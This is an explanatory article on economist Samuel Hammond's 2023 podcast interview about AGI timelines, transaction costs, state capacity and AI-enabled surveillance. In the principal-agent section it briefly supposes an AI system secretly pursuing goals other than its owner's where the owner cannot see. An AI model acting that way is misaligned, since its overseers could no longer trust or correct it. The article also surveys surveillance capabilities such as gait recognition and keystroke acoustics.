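# Samuel Hammond on the Future of Life Institute podcast: AGI and institutions

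## The interview and the ideas it assumes

The Future of Life Institute released *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption* on 20 October 2023. In this podcast interview, which runs two and a quarter hours, the economist Samuel Hammond discusses what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to governments, firms and other institutions. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across tasks in general. Hammond prefers the term "human-level intelligence" because people who disagree about when AGI will come often mean different things by "AGI".

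Hammond is a Canadian who moved to Washington in 2015 for a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, part of George Mason University. He has also worked as an economist for the Canadian government and directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, another research organisation. At the time of the interview he was senior economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, formerly called the Lincoln Network, that tries to connect Silicon Valley and Washington. The Lincoln Network's announcement of his appointment, *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist*, already listed AI's effect on American institutions among his subjects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026) lists him as chief economist and director of AI policy.

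Hammond's interviewer, Gus Docker, hosts and directs the podcast and studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen. The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014. Its *Our mission* gives its purpose as steering powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks. It works through policy, public outreach and grants. *The Cognitive Revolution*, another AI podcast, reposted the conversation on 30 December 2023, and a full transcript accompanies its *AGI and Institutional Disruption*.

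Earlier in 2023, Hammond had written much of what he later told Docker. In early May he called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, a government programme to build and test the riskiest models in secure data centres, and on 15 May he expanded on the proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He then made the institutional argument in the foundation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series that also ran on his blog, Second Best. Part I came out on 23 August, Part II on 28 August and Part III on 11 September. He paused the series to write the foundation's *Why AGI Is Closer than You Think* (2023), dated 22 September, explaining that the Leviathan arguments "hinge on the trajectory of AI more broadly". The first three parts had only named his preferred outcome, which Docker asked about in October, and Part III had deferred discussion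 of it to a fourth instalment.

Hammond returned to the Future of Life Institute podcast on 22 August 2024 for *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating*, an episode that drew on his essay *Ninety-five Theses on AI*. Its subjects included AI agents, open-source models, superintelligence as an ideological goal, whether the United States would nationalise AI companies, and how technical change leads to regime change.

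### The argument in outline

Hammond does not lay out his case as a list of premises, but the interview and the essays yield one:

1. AI that matches people on most tasks is near, perhaps within the decade.
2. Such AI, along with the weaker systems that precede it, sharply lowers the cost of finding information, striking bargains and checking that people keep them.
3. Firms, public agencies and states owe much of their present shape to those costs, so a large change in the costs will change the institutions.
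4. Private organisations take up AI faster than liberal governments do, and gradually replace the services of governments that are slow to adapt.
5. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, then arrives in a world whose public institutions are too weak to deal with it.

Hammond complains that people who worry about AI mostly focus on its direct effects and overlook the second-order effects, which come from how people and institutions respond. In the early 2000s, for example, discussions of internet safety were about identity theft and child exploitation. Few participants foresaw that the internet would help protesters bring down governments in the Arab Spring.

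Some of Hammond's premises depend on timing more than others. The models of 2023 were already making monitoring cheaper, and his examples come from that year, so if human-level AI took twice as long as he expected, institutions could still change as he describes, but more slowly. The final premise depends more on timing. In 2023 Hammond put superintelligence in the 2040s, a decade or more after human-level AI, and Part III of *AI and Leviathan* stipulates that human-level AI does not set off a rapid leap beyond it. His argument requires those years because governments need time to decay. If the gap were a year or two, governments would face superintelligence in roughly their present state. That might be bad enough, but for reasons that have little to do with his argument.

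### Why firms and governments exist

The economics comes from Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist. If markets work so well, a business could hire everyone by the job and own nothing. Coase answered that using the market has its own costs, now called transaction costs. Hammond sorts them into three kinds. A buyer has to search for a supplier and a price, then bargain (his example is haggling with a taxi driver), then monitor the work, since a contractor may cut corners when no one is watching. When these costs are high, a company does better to bring the work inside, where a manager can watch it.

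A made-up example shows how the boundary moves. An outside firm will do a job for $100, and finding the firm, agreeing terms and checking the work cost another $30. Doing the job in-house costs $95 plus $25 for supervision, so the company keeps it in-house for $120 rather than paying $130. If AI cuts the $30 to $5, buying from outside costs only $105, and the company switches. But if AI also cuts the cost of supervision to $5, the in-house total falls to $100 and the job stays where it was. Coase's theory therefore gives good reason to expect institutions to change when transaction costs collapse, but it does not settle whether they will shrink or grow.

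Part II of *AI and Leviathan* extends the reasoning to government, which also does some things itself and leaves others to private contracts. National defence is close to a pure public good because it protects people whether or not they pay. But private builders can supply roads, and Hammond pointed out to Docker that private associations run many of Sweden's. Highways are harder to build privately, and Docker gave the example of a builder who has to negotiate with 500 landowners, whereas a government can expropriate the land. Hammond agreed and added the example of the American power grid, where high-voltage lines have to cross state borders and local objectors can delay them.

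Hammond counts all of this as transaction costs, but the road example involves two different problems. The first is that five hundred negotiations take time and lawyers, and AI could plausibly make them faster and cheaper. The second is that a landowner whose field the road cannot avoid has a reason to hold out for a large share of the road's value, and faster bargaining would not change that. Some of the case for public roads would therefore remain even if negotiation took no time or paperwork.

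Part II makes a similar argument about pollution. A state could in principle create property rights over the air and let their owners bargain with factories, but in practice taxing the factories is cheaper. Hammond also uses transaction costs to explain why most rich countries guarantee health insurance without owning the hospitals, with Britain's National Health Service as his exception. He notes a difference between firms and states that matters for the rest of his argument. A company that keeps the wrong things in-house loses money, and either reorganises or fails. Governments face weaker pressure, from bondholders, from workers and investors who can leave, and at the extreme from revolt, so they can stay badly organised for a long time.

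Hammond expects the coming improvement in monitoring, brought by AI, to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, but the best historical evidence in Part II fits that forecast awkwardly. He cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the United States federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, which let the two economists estimate what happened when politicians could monitor distant officials more closely. They found that better monitoring was an important driver of bureaucratic growth, so the last great improvement in monitoring made the American state bigger. Hammond sees the difficulty and leaves open whether AI will expand the bureaucracy. His forecast of relative decline needs two extra claims, that constitutional rights will keep governments from using the most intrusive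 tools and that private organisations will adopt AI much faster.

Monitoring matters so much here because of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal (an employer, a minister, a voter) relies on an agent to act for them, but the agent has their own interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Principals usually respond by supervising agents, paying them by results or hiring people they already trust, but each remedy is expensive or limited. Mastrorocco and Teso found that where monitoring was costly, states stayed small and relied on personal networks.

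Hammond thinks AI can reduce the principal-agent problem in two ways. It can monitor human agents, and he imagines a manager asking Microsoft's office assistant which employee was most productive that week. It can also replace them. There is no principal-agent problem, he told Docker, if the agent does exactly as asked, works around the clock and "doesn't steal from the till". But an AI system that pursued something other than what its owner wanted, where the owner could not see, would be an ordinary principal-agent problem with a much faster agent. The collapse in agency costs that Hammond expects therefore depends on a fair amount of success in making AI systems do what people intend.

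### Hobbes, the corridor and state capacity

Coase's reasoning treats government as a way to reduce costs. Hammond takes his other account of the state from Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, after the English Civil War. Hobbes argued that without a common power over them, people are free to attack one another, and even those who prefer peace cannot count on their neighbours to keep it. Everyone therefore has reason to arm and perhaps to strike first. They escape by handing enforcement to a sovereign strong enough to punish whoever breaks the peace. In Hammond's paraphrase, people give up their "natural liberties", such as the liberty to kill, in return for a higher form of freedom.

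Part II restates this in economic terms. A negative externality is a cost that one person's action imposes on others, and technology that lets individuals do more also lets them impose larger costs on each other. Where those costs are high, Hammond expects either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. He illustrates this by imagining that everyone suddenly acquires x-ray glasses. This leads Hammond, who was an anarchist as a teenager, to warn libertarians that putting powerful tools in everyone's hands may reduce freedom.

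Hammond's historical model is the English Civil War, which Hobbes lived through. In Part I, he grants that the war had many immediate causes but treats the printing press as an underlying one. The press was by then about two centuries old, but Hammond argues that printed output only took off around the time of the war, and that the collapse of legal controls on printing helped religious dissenters find one another. He dates the collapse to 1643, but the controls broke down in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that had enforced them. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. The earlier date suits his argument better because it puts the collapse before the fighting, which began in 1642, though the order of events alone doesn't show that the collapse helped cause the war.

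Hammond places liberty between the civil war that comes from too little state and the tyranny that comes from too much. He takes his picture of this middle ground from *The Narrow Corridor*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. In their account, liberty lasts only while state and society stay in balance. The state becomes despotic if society is too weak to check it, and cannot protect anyone if it is too weak for its society. Hammond calls the corridor a "saddle path", an economist's term for a route that a system holds only if it stays exactly on course. Small departures tend to grow, which is why he thinks a shock to one side could be so dangerous.

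Part II compares Switzerland with Afghanistan to show that a weak state is not the same as a free society. Both countries have mountains and a history of clans, and in both the central government leaves a lot to the regions. Switzerland's 26 cantons have wide autonomy within a dependable legal order, and the country regularly comes near the top of international rankings of freedom. In Hammond's account, terrain and clan loyalties kept a working state from forming in Afghanistan, and the TalibanSupplied order as a last resort, by repressive means. The comparison cannot test a theory, because the two countries also differ in wealth and in how often foreign armies have invaded them. It does show that Hammond is afraid of losing the legal order that makes Swiss decentralisation work.

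He has kept the framework since. In *AGI, governments, and free societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, towards a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its legitimacy to private actors equipped with AGI. Hammond wants a constrained Leviathan, a government that is capable but limited by law.

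"Capable" here refers to state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A state can have large budgets and sweeping legal powers but little capacity. Hammond thinks American state capacity has been falling for decades, and told Docker that the Internal Revenue Service still runs on a system from the Kennedy years. His argument, however, depends less on the absolute level of state capacity than on how it compares with the abilities of everyone the state deals with. For example, if accountants now have AI and the tax office does not, the office is less capable relative to them even if it works as well as it did last year.

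## The case for human-level AI within the decade

Docker began by asking why Hammond expected AGI sooner than most people. Hammond replied that he did not know what most people thought, but that their behaviour showed what they assumed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Congress that something like AGI might arrive this decade, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had asked about music royalties. Hammond said her question suggested a long timeline, though he did not call it a bad question. He put the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had borrowed enough to double his investment in the stock market, at the other extreme.

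Hammond expected that by the end of the 2020s AI could in principle learn to do anything people do by being shown examples. He judged AI by its output, so if experts could not tell a machine's scientific paper from a colleague's, he saw little practical point in asking whether the machine was really intelligent. He granted that the models of 2023 stopped learning when their training ended, whereas people learn continuously, and that nobody knew how far such models could work on their own.

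Hammond expects such output because human brains produced the data on which the models train. In his September essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he argues that past a certain point, the best way to compress a mass of human writing is to describe the process that wrote it. He adds that if a shorter program than the brain's existed, evolution would have found it. That goes too far, since evolution can only modify what it has already built, and Hammond himself attributes the variety of the brain's circuits to "evolutionary path dependence" in the same essay. A model might therefore imitate human writing by a route that no brain uses. The difference would not matter to an employer, at least until the work went beyond anything in the training data.

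Hammond thinks computing power, or compute, is the main barrier to human-level AI, though "it's not all we need". Human brains are built almost like chimpanzee brains but are about three times bigger. The human genome holds at most 725 megabytes, too little to specify a brain in detail, so the brain must grow from fairly simple principles. He also cites work that approximated a single cortical neuron with an artificial network of five to eight layers, and concludes that an artificial neocortex is within reach. The same result could weaken his case, because matching a brain takes more compute if each neuron is equivalent to a small network.

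Better architectures may also be necessary. Reasoning as an economist, Hammond is confident that ten years of heavy investment will turn up the right mixture of methods. His confidence resembles that of Julian Simon, who bet against the biologist Paul Ehrlich that commodities would not become scarcer. Simon only had to believe that high prices would send people looking for oil, without foreseeing fracking. But money can speed up a search without making its end predictable, so Hammond needed another basis for a date.

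### The Direct Approach

Hammond took the date from the Direct Approach, a forecasting model that the research group Epoch AI put online in 2023. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) describe the method in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They choose a task, such as writing scientific papers, and ask how much text an expert judge would have to read to tell the AI's work from a person's. If the judge would need more text than a paper contains, they count the AI as competent. An AI can also be competent without passing this test, as when a program plays superb Go in a style no human would mistake for their own. The method gives a rough upper limit on the compute required, because developers may find an approach that needs less compute than imitation.

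Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their average error, the loss L, follows a scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Tᵝ

N is the number of parameters in the model and T is the number of tokens it trains on. In 2022, DeepMind researchers estimated the constants from more than 400 models, including Chinchilla, which the law is usually named after. Adding parameters and text shrinks the last two terms but not E. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret E as the entropy of the text itself, the unpredictability that would remain for someone who knew exactly how people write. DeepMind estimated E at 1.69 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

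Hammond's essay loosely describes cross-entropy, the technical name for L, as the number of bits required to tell two streams of data apart. A perfect imitation of human writing would be indistinguishable from it, yet would still have a cross-entropy of 1.69 nats per token. A judge can use only the difference D = L − E, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which falls to zero for a perfect imitation. Since E is fixed, lowering L also lowers D, so Hammond's conclusion still holds.

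Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a text is human. Each token shifts the log odds by D on average, so reaching 100-to-1 takes about ln(100)/D tokens. If D is 0.01 nats per token, that is 460 tokens, less than a page. If D is 0.001, it is 4,600 tokens, most of an average scientific paper. These figures assume an ideal judge who knows the exact probability of every word. Real readers miss a lot, so Epoch AI multiplies these token counts by a "slowdown factor", for which its staff guessed a median of 53.

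Hammond's essay puts the requirement at roughly 10³² arithmetic operations. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) gives a formula for checking this, in which D is about 1,070 divided by the training compute raised to the power 0.154. At 10³² operations, D is 0.013. An ideal judge would then need about 365 tokens to reach 100-to-1 odds, and a judge 53 times slower would need about 19,000, or three to four papers. That is near the middle of the range that Epoch AI thought sufficient to automate science.

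The date follows from growth rates. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the interview, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, so 10³² is five million times more. In Hammond's essay, training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, and better algorithms double its effect about every nine months. Together, these increase effective compute about 10.6-fold a year, and at that rate a five-million-fold increase takes six and a half years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives 2029, which is also the most likely year in the forecast Hammond quoted. The forecast's median was 2036, partly because spending and algorithmic progress reach limits in many of the simulations.

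"Compute" in this forecast includes a great deal of progress in chips and algorithms. At the prices Epoch AI assumed for 2023, 10³² operations would have cost about $250 trillion, more than two years of world output. Liu, using different assumptions, estimated the cost at about 200 years of world output and concluded that the first AGI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

The slowdown factor is a guess, which Liu tried to replace with a measurement. He used an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 60% to 70% of the time, from which he inferred a slowdown of only 5 to 14. If the true figure is 10, fooling a reader for 19,000 tokens takes about 50,000 times more compute, which adds less than five years at a growth rate of 10.6-fold a year. The growth rates matter more than the slowdown factor. When Rose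 Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put in forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress from a 2022 tournament, the median date moved to 2052 with the experts' figures and 2065 with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, which looks far too low after the data-centre boom.

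On 20 October 2023, the day the podcast came out, Epoch AI raised its model's assumptions about spending and algorithms, and its published median forecast is now 2029. Convergence Analysis, a research group that tested the model in 2024, found that plausible changes to the guessed inputs could delay the median by decades, while a corrected version of the Chinchilla scaling law brought it forward.

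Hammond told Docker that the authors he had spoken to leaned towards 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI warns that the model's output does not represent its authors' "all-things-considered views". In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett wrote that the method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI. Hammond also told Docker that the model accounts for how much entropy the brain processes, but it uses the entropy of text and no measurements of the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu presented their method as an alternative to forecasts built on comparisons with biology.

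The best known of those is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Bio Anchors* report, whose record suggests how compute-based forecasts can go wrong. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges its premises impressively accurate but its date about twenty years too late. A passage from the retrospective, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, attributes the error to algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year, far faster than Cotra had assumed. Hammond's expectation of "many surprises on the upside" was right in this case.

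### Universality and the hard steps

Hammond has two further reasons to think that finding the right algorithms is easier than it looks. One, which he calls universality, is that networks trained separately, even on different data, often arrive at similar internal representations, some of which resemble the brain's. His main example is vision, where the early layers of image networks detect edges and simple shapes, much as the visual cortex does.

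Docker found this surprising, because evolution had to economise on energy and a data centre does not face the same limits. In his essay, Hammond argues that training also uses energy and so favours efficient representations, but the training objective does not include energy use. He gave Docker a better argument, which was that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to find simple solutions, and simple solutions to the same problem are more likely to coincide. He claimed only a "weak universality", in which a change of coordinates can often turn one network's representation into another's.

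Later work supports that version. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between the numerical codes that different language models assign to texts, without any matched pairs to learn from. That would hardly be possible unless the codes shared a common structure. But Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that draw the same picture, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and others by gradient descent. The outputs were nearly identical, but the evolved networks had tidy parts that each controlled one feature, while in the trained networks control of those features was scattered and tangled. Results from such small networks don't settle how large models work, but they show that a network can match an output without recovering the process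 behind it. This is compatible with Hammond's economic test but harder to reconcile with his claim that human-like representations are "virtually inevitable".

His other reason comes from the history of life. Getting from a lifeless planet to the transistor took a long series of improbable steps, including the first self-copying molecules, multicellular organisms, and settled societies. Each solution was hard to find, but once found, it reinforced itself and spread. Life on Earth also appeared almost as early as the universe allowed. Hammond infers that the steps "aren't as hard as they look", and that AGI, which he considers another such step, is also easier than it looks.

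Survivors would find that their planet had passed its hard steps quickly however hard the steps were, because only successful planets have anyone on them to look back. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use a model of this effect that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. If planets stay habitable for six billion years and must pass two steps, one that would take 60 billion years on average and one that would take six trillion, nearly all fail. On the few that succeed, each step takes about two billion years on average, even though the second is a hundred times harder, and about two billion years remain at the end.

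Our early arrival also needs a different explanation. In Carter's model, the chance that a planet produces advanced life rises with the available time to the power of the number of hard steps. With six steps, a planet that lasts ten times longer has a million times the chance, so most advanced life should appear far in the future around long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues explain why we are early. If some civilisations expand quickly and fill the universe, later ones have no empty region in which to evolve, so anyone who finds an empty sky must be early. Hanson and colleagues call these expanding civilisations "grabby" and estimate that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Hammond agrees that we may be in the first cohort, but in their model that cohort is sparse because the steps are extremely hard.

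There are alternatives to their explanation. Planets around small, long-lived stars may be uninhabitable, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machine civilisations could expand without making themselves visible. None of these alternatives restores Hammond's inference, but he has little need of it. As he points out in his essay, AI developers don't have to repeat evolution's search, because they already have its result, the brain, and a vast record of what the brain produces.

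### Why interest rates did not signal AGI

At the end of the interview, Docker raised an objection from financial markets that Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish had made earlier in 2023 in *AGI and the EMH* (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis). People have less reason to save if AGI is about to make everyone rich, and no reason if it is about to kill everyone. Either way, savings shrink and real (after-inflation) interest rates should rise. Long-term real rates were low, so markets did not expect AGI soon.

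Hammond replied that interest rates had risen and that anticipation of an AI investment boom might be part of the reason. He admitted that there were many confounding factors, most obviously central banks' fight against inflation. His main answer was that markets have little foresight about technology. If they priced everything correctly, he said, Silicon Valley would not exist. Pension funds and governments hold much of the world's capital and invest it cautiously, and a trader who is right too early can run out of money before the bet pays off.

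Hammond's example was Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs. Image generators were turning its product into a commodity, yet its market value had barely moved, and he thought it could be "a $50 stock" or worth nothing. In January 2025 the company agreed to merge with its rival Getty Images on terms that offered shareholders a cash option of about $29 a share. By then it was also earning money by licensing its pictures to AI developers. Hammond had considered the possibility of Shutterstock using the pictures to train its own image model, but thought this would take sales from its existing business.

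The example supports Hammond on the direction of the share price but has little bearing on interest rates. To doubt Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, one has to think, as Hammond did, that bond investors had missed something large, even though they had far more money at stake than Shutterstock's shareholders. If he was right, low rates are weak evidence against early AGI, but the rise in rates isn't evidence for it either.

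### What people would still do

Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by pointing to the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do. When machines took over farm work, people found other jobs. Docker asked where workers would go if AI and robots could do everything, including caring for people.

Hammond thought some of the change would come as leisure. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that technical progress would greatly shorten working hours, and they have fallen, though less than he hoped. With AGI, a few hours' work a day might earn $100,000 a year. Other work would survive because buyers care where things come from. An atom-by-atom copy of the Mona Lisa would not sell at auction as the original would, and Hammond listens to certain commentators because of who they are. People would also keep competing for whatever stays scarce,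 such as a flat in the fashionable part of town. And they would keep watching each other compete, as they do in chess, which is more popular than ever even though computers have long beaten everyone at it.

Docker asked what would stop someone from inventing a charming chess player who was secretly an AI. Hammond couldn't rule it out, but said that whoever made money from the fake would spend it and so create jobs somewhere. This is the weakest part of his answer. Spending creates demand for goods, but if AI makes them more cheaply than people do, little of the money may go to wages. His other examples are stronger because they don't depend on people being cheaper than machines.

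Hammond predicted a split within the professions. He said lawyers' incomes once clustered around $60,000, and a second cluster formed at six figures in the 2000s as big firms used legal databases to get more from their junior staff. The well-known American data behind this cover the starting salaries of new law graduates, not the incomes of all lawyers, and competition between large firms for recruits also raised the upper cluster. Hammond expected AI to repeat the pattern and produce a "100x lawyer". Later, he thought, people would bypass the licensed professions by taking their blood test results to a chatbot, even if the law still required a doctor to sign, like a lift attendant pressing the button.

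### The last fax machine

All of this assumes that employers can put AI to use quickly. Earlier automation was slow because companies had to rebuild the work around it. A shoe factory, for example, had to break shoemaking into repetitive motions before a machine could take over. Hammond argued that general AI would remove this step because it could watch someone's screen for an hour or two and then carry on with the same forms and software, however antiquated. He told Docker that AGI would probably arrive "before we get rid of the last fax machine".

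Docker expected something more gradual, with AI taking over perhaps 20% of tasks, then 40%, then 60%. Hammond agreed, and said the pace would depend on how reliable the AI had to be for each task. Regulators want self-driving cars to be far safer than human drivers, while programmers were already using tools that wrote half their code, which they then fixed.

Completing whole jobs is a harder test than completing single tasks. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The figure is more than a year old, a long time in this field, so it is a baseline rather than a measure of what agents can do in late 2026.

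Epoch AI applied a stricter standard the same month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six models tasks from its own research and graded their work as it would its staff's. None met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They fell short on these tasks by Hammond's test, which is whether experts can tell a model's output from human work.

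According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, forecasters' timelines shortened after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, lengthened in the second half of 2025 and shortened again in early 2026. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one author of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, gives a median of 2035 for AGI as of January 2026. By April, he and a co-author had shortened their forecasts for superhuman coders, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Hammond's date is on the early side of this range but is no longer unusual.

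## How AI could strengthen or displace the state

One of Hammond's examples of cheaper monitoring was the game publisher Activision, which announced in 2023 that it would use language models to moderate voice chat in *Call of Duty*. Older filters searched for banned words, and people got round them with substitutes such as "unalived" for "murdered". A language model can look for any talk of killing, whatever words the speaker uses. Hammond said that, in principle, someone could use the same approach to check footage from a camera in every house for crimes.

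Hammond thinks government offices could gain as much from AI as companies. He described bureaucracies as a "fleshy API" (an API is an interface that lets programs exchange data), in which officials take in one document, apply some judgement and pass on another. The official in charge of the monthly jobs report at the Bureau of Labor Statistics might one day only need to ask Excel for the five most interesting trends. This example underrates the job, because most of the work behind the report is surveying households and employers. Hammond was more interested in what happens to the official afterwards. A company would move that person to other work, but government posts tend to stay as they are, so he expects companies to reorganise around AI first.

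Other transaction costs may fall more slowly than monitoring costs. In *the black chord*, the blogger readsfast (2026) wonders whether AI will soon be good at choosing partners, as in hiring, because the results of those choices come in too slowly to train a model on. If that is right, monitoring a contractor will become cheap well before finding a good one does.

Considering only AI's direct effects is what Hammond calls the horseless carriage fallacy. Someone who saw the first cars as carriages without horses could have predicted fewer horses, but not the highways or the new economic geography that came with them. Hammond borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. When something exciting happens at a hockey game, the people in front stand up to see better, and each row behind them has to stand too, until everyone is standing and nobody has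 a better view than before. Because this can happen without anyone doing anything wrong, Hammond thinks rules against misusing AI will miss much of its effect.

### The x-ray glasses

In Part I of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond imagines that everyone suddenly has access to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing, and even work on old photographs. People might hope to agree not to use them, but they would face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a world without the glasses is worth 3 to each person, a world where everybody wears them is worth 2, being the only wearer is worth 4, and being the only person without them is worth 1. Each person does better with the glasses whatever the others do (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so everyone ends up with 2, although they would all have preferred 3.

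Docker suggested that people might carry their existing norms of tact into the way they use AI. Hammond replied with the example of glasses that tell you whether your date is bored. Most people would rather such glasses did not exist, but each of them would want a pair. Societies do keep some agreements not to pry. Most people leave their neighbours' post unopened, partly because they would be ashamed to get caught. But Hammond's argument depends heavily on the glasses looking like ordinary ones, because a norm is hard to keep up when nobody can see who is breaking it.

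If abstaining fails, Hammond sees three ways to respond. People could stop caring about nudity and privacy. They could adapt by lining their walls and wearing lead underwear. Or the government could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear, which would itself require a surveillance apparatus. He notes that America did all three after the September 2001 attacks, when it fortified its airports, passed the Patriot Act and got used to the new security. He thinks it overreacted, and cites an estimate that fear of flying caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in a year. He expects few people to misuse AI, but those few may be enough to determine the rules for everyone, just as a few people's peanut allergies can keep peanuts out of a shared space.

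### What AI can extract from data

Hammond says the glasses are "barely a metaphor", because AI already extracts information that people do not know they are giving away. His examples are real, though some are narrower than he made them sound. By 2018, police in Beijing and Shanghai were using software that identifies people by their walk. In 2023, British researchers identified 93% of keystrokes from sound recorded over Zoom, but they had trained their model on the same laptop, and a stranger's keyboard would be harder. In the Wi-Fi study that Hammond shows in Part I, Jiaqi Geng and colleagues estimated people's poses from the way their bodies disturbed the signal. Accuracy fell in room layouts that were not in the training data. Researchers at MIT had already tracked poses through walls in 2018, with purpose-built radio equipment.

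Hammond also points out that better models can extract new information from old data. Astronomers can find new galaxies in old surveys. Similarly, someone might recover a password from a call recorded years ago or identify a person who once gave an anonymous interview, and the people affected could not have taken precautions because the technique did not exist at the time.

Hammond's claim about lie detection is much less well supported. In the transcript on The Cognitive Revolution, he says that existing systems are over 95% accurate "from just visual video recordings". In August he had put the figure at "> 93%" for a snapshot of a face. Researchers have reported accuracy above 95%, but on small collections of clips. One widely used collection has 121 videos from court trials, and a system that scored 96% on it used sound and transcripts as well as video. These scores do not show that a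 system using only video could detect lies told by new people in new settings.

Even a lie detector that really was 95% accurate would flag more true statements than lies if lies were rare. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 statements, of which 20 are lies, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of the lies and 95% of the true statements. It catches 19 of the lies but also flags 49 of the 980 true statements, so nearly three-quarters of the statements it flags are true. An employer might use it anyway, because turning down a job applicant doesn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

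### Why monitoring would move into private hands

Hammond bases his case for private monitoring on this difference between employers and courts. In Part II of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he supposes that lie detectors become 99.999% reliable. A defendant could still refuse the test, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Federal law also stops most private employers from demanding lie-detector tests, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce it once employers could test an employee using a secret recording of their face.

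Hammond calls liberal societies open only "at the meta-level". Americans have freedom of speech against their government but not inside a Walmart, and comedy clubs can take their customers' phones at the door. Western governments, unlike China's, mostly cannot impose the most intrusive monitoring themselves, so he expects people to get protection from AI's dangers by joining private organisations that monitor their members. Since those organisations also adopt AI faster, he predicts a "net weakening" of liberal governments relative to the rest of society.

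However, data that private firms collect may end up with the state, because American agencies can buy location data from brokers or subpoena a company's records. The government can also punish a firm that tries to limit surveillance. In March 2026, the Hoover Institution (2026) discussed one such case, the AI company Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

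### Uber and the choice between providers

Hammond gives the rise of Uber and Lyft as an example of displacement, calling it a regime change in miniature. City commissions used to control taxis through licences and exams. Uber and Lyft replaced these with ratings, set fares and their own procedures for disputes, and by Hammond's figures the taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. But New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission survived and extended its authority to the new market. It licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city limited the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers.

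Docker objected that people who dislike the rules at Walmart or Facebook can go to Target or X, and that governments would presumably protect this freedom to choose. Hammond agreed, saying that choice and competition make private rules tolerable, whereas people in China have only one system and can neither leave it nor change it. He described Uber's passenger rating as a social credit score that people accept because they have alternatives, and said such scoring becomes a problem when a single score follows a person everywhere.

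Docker then asked whether growing danger might force people to join such services or drop out of society. Hammond answered with an example from insurance. If half the members of a pool cost $1,000 a year and half cost $3,000, everyone pays $2,000. An insurer that can identify the cheaper half offers them cover for $1,200. They leave, and the others have to pay $3,000. Hammond expects AI to find differences like these in all kinds of data, and employers and neighbourhoods to sort people in the same way. This answers Docker better than Hammond's first reply did. People with five-star records would have plenty of providers to choose from, but every provider might turn away people with poor records.

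### The techno-feudalist scenario

Part III of the Foundation for American Innovation series applies this reasoning to the whole state and assumes that American government hardly changes. Hammond calls the result techno-feudalism, though he told Docker he meant the word descriptively and that some people would prefer to live that way. His model is the airport, where passengers accept searches and face scans in return for security, and the operator can exclude anyone who refuses.

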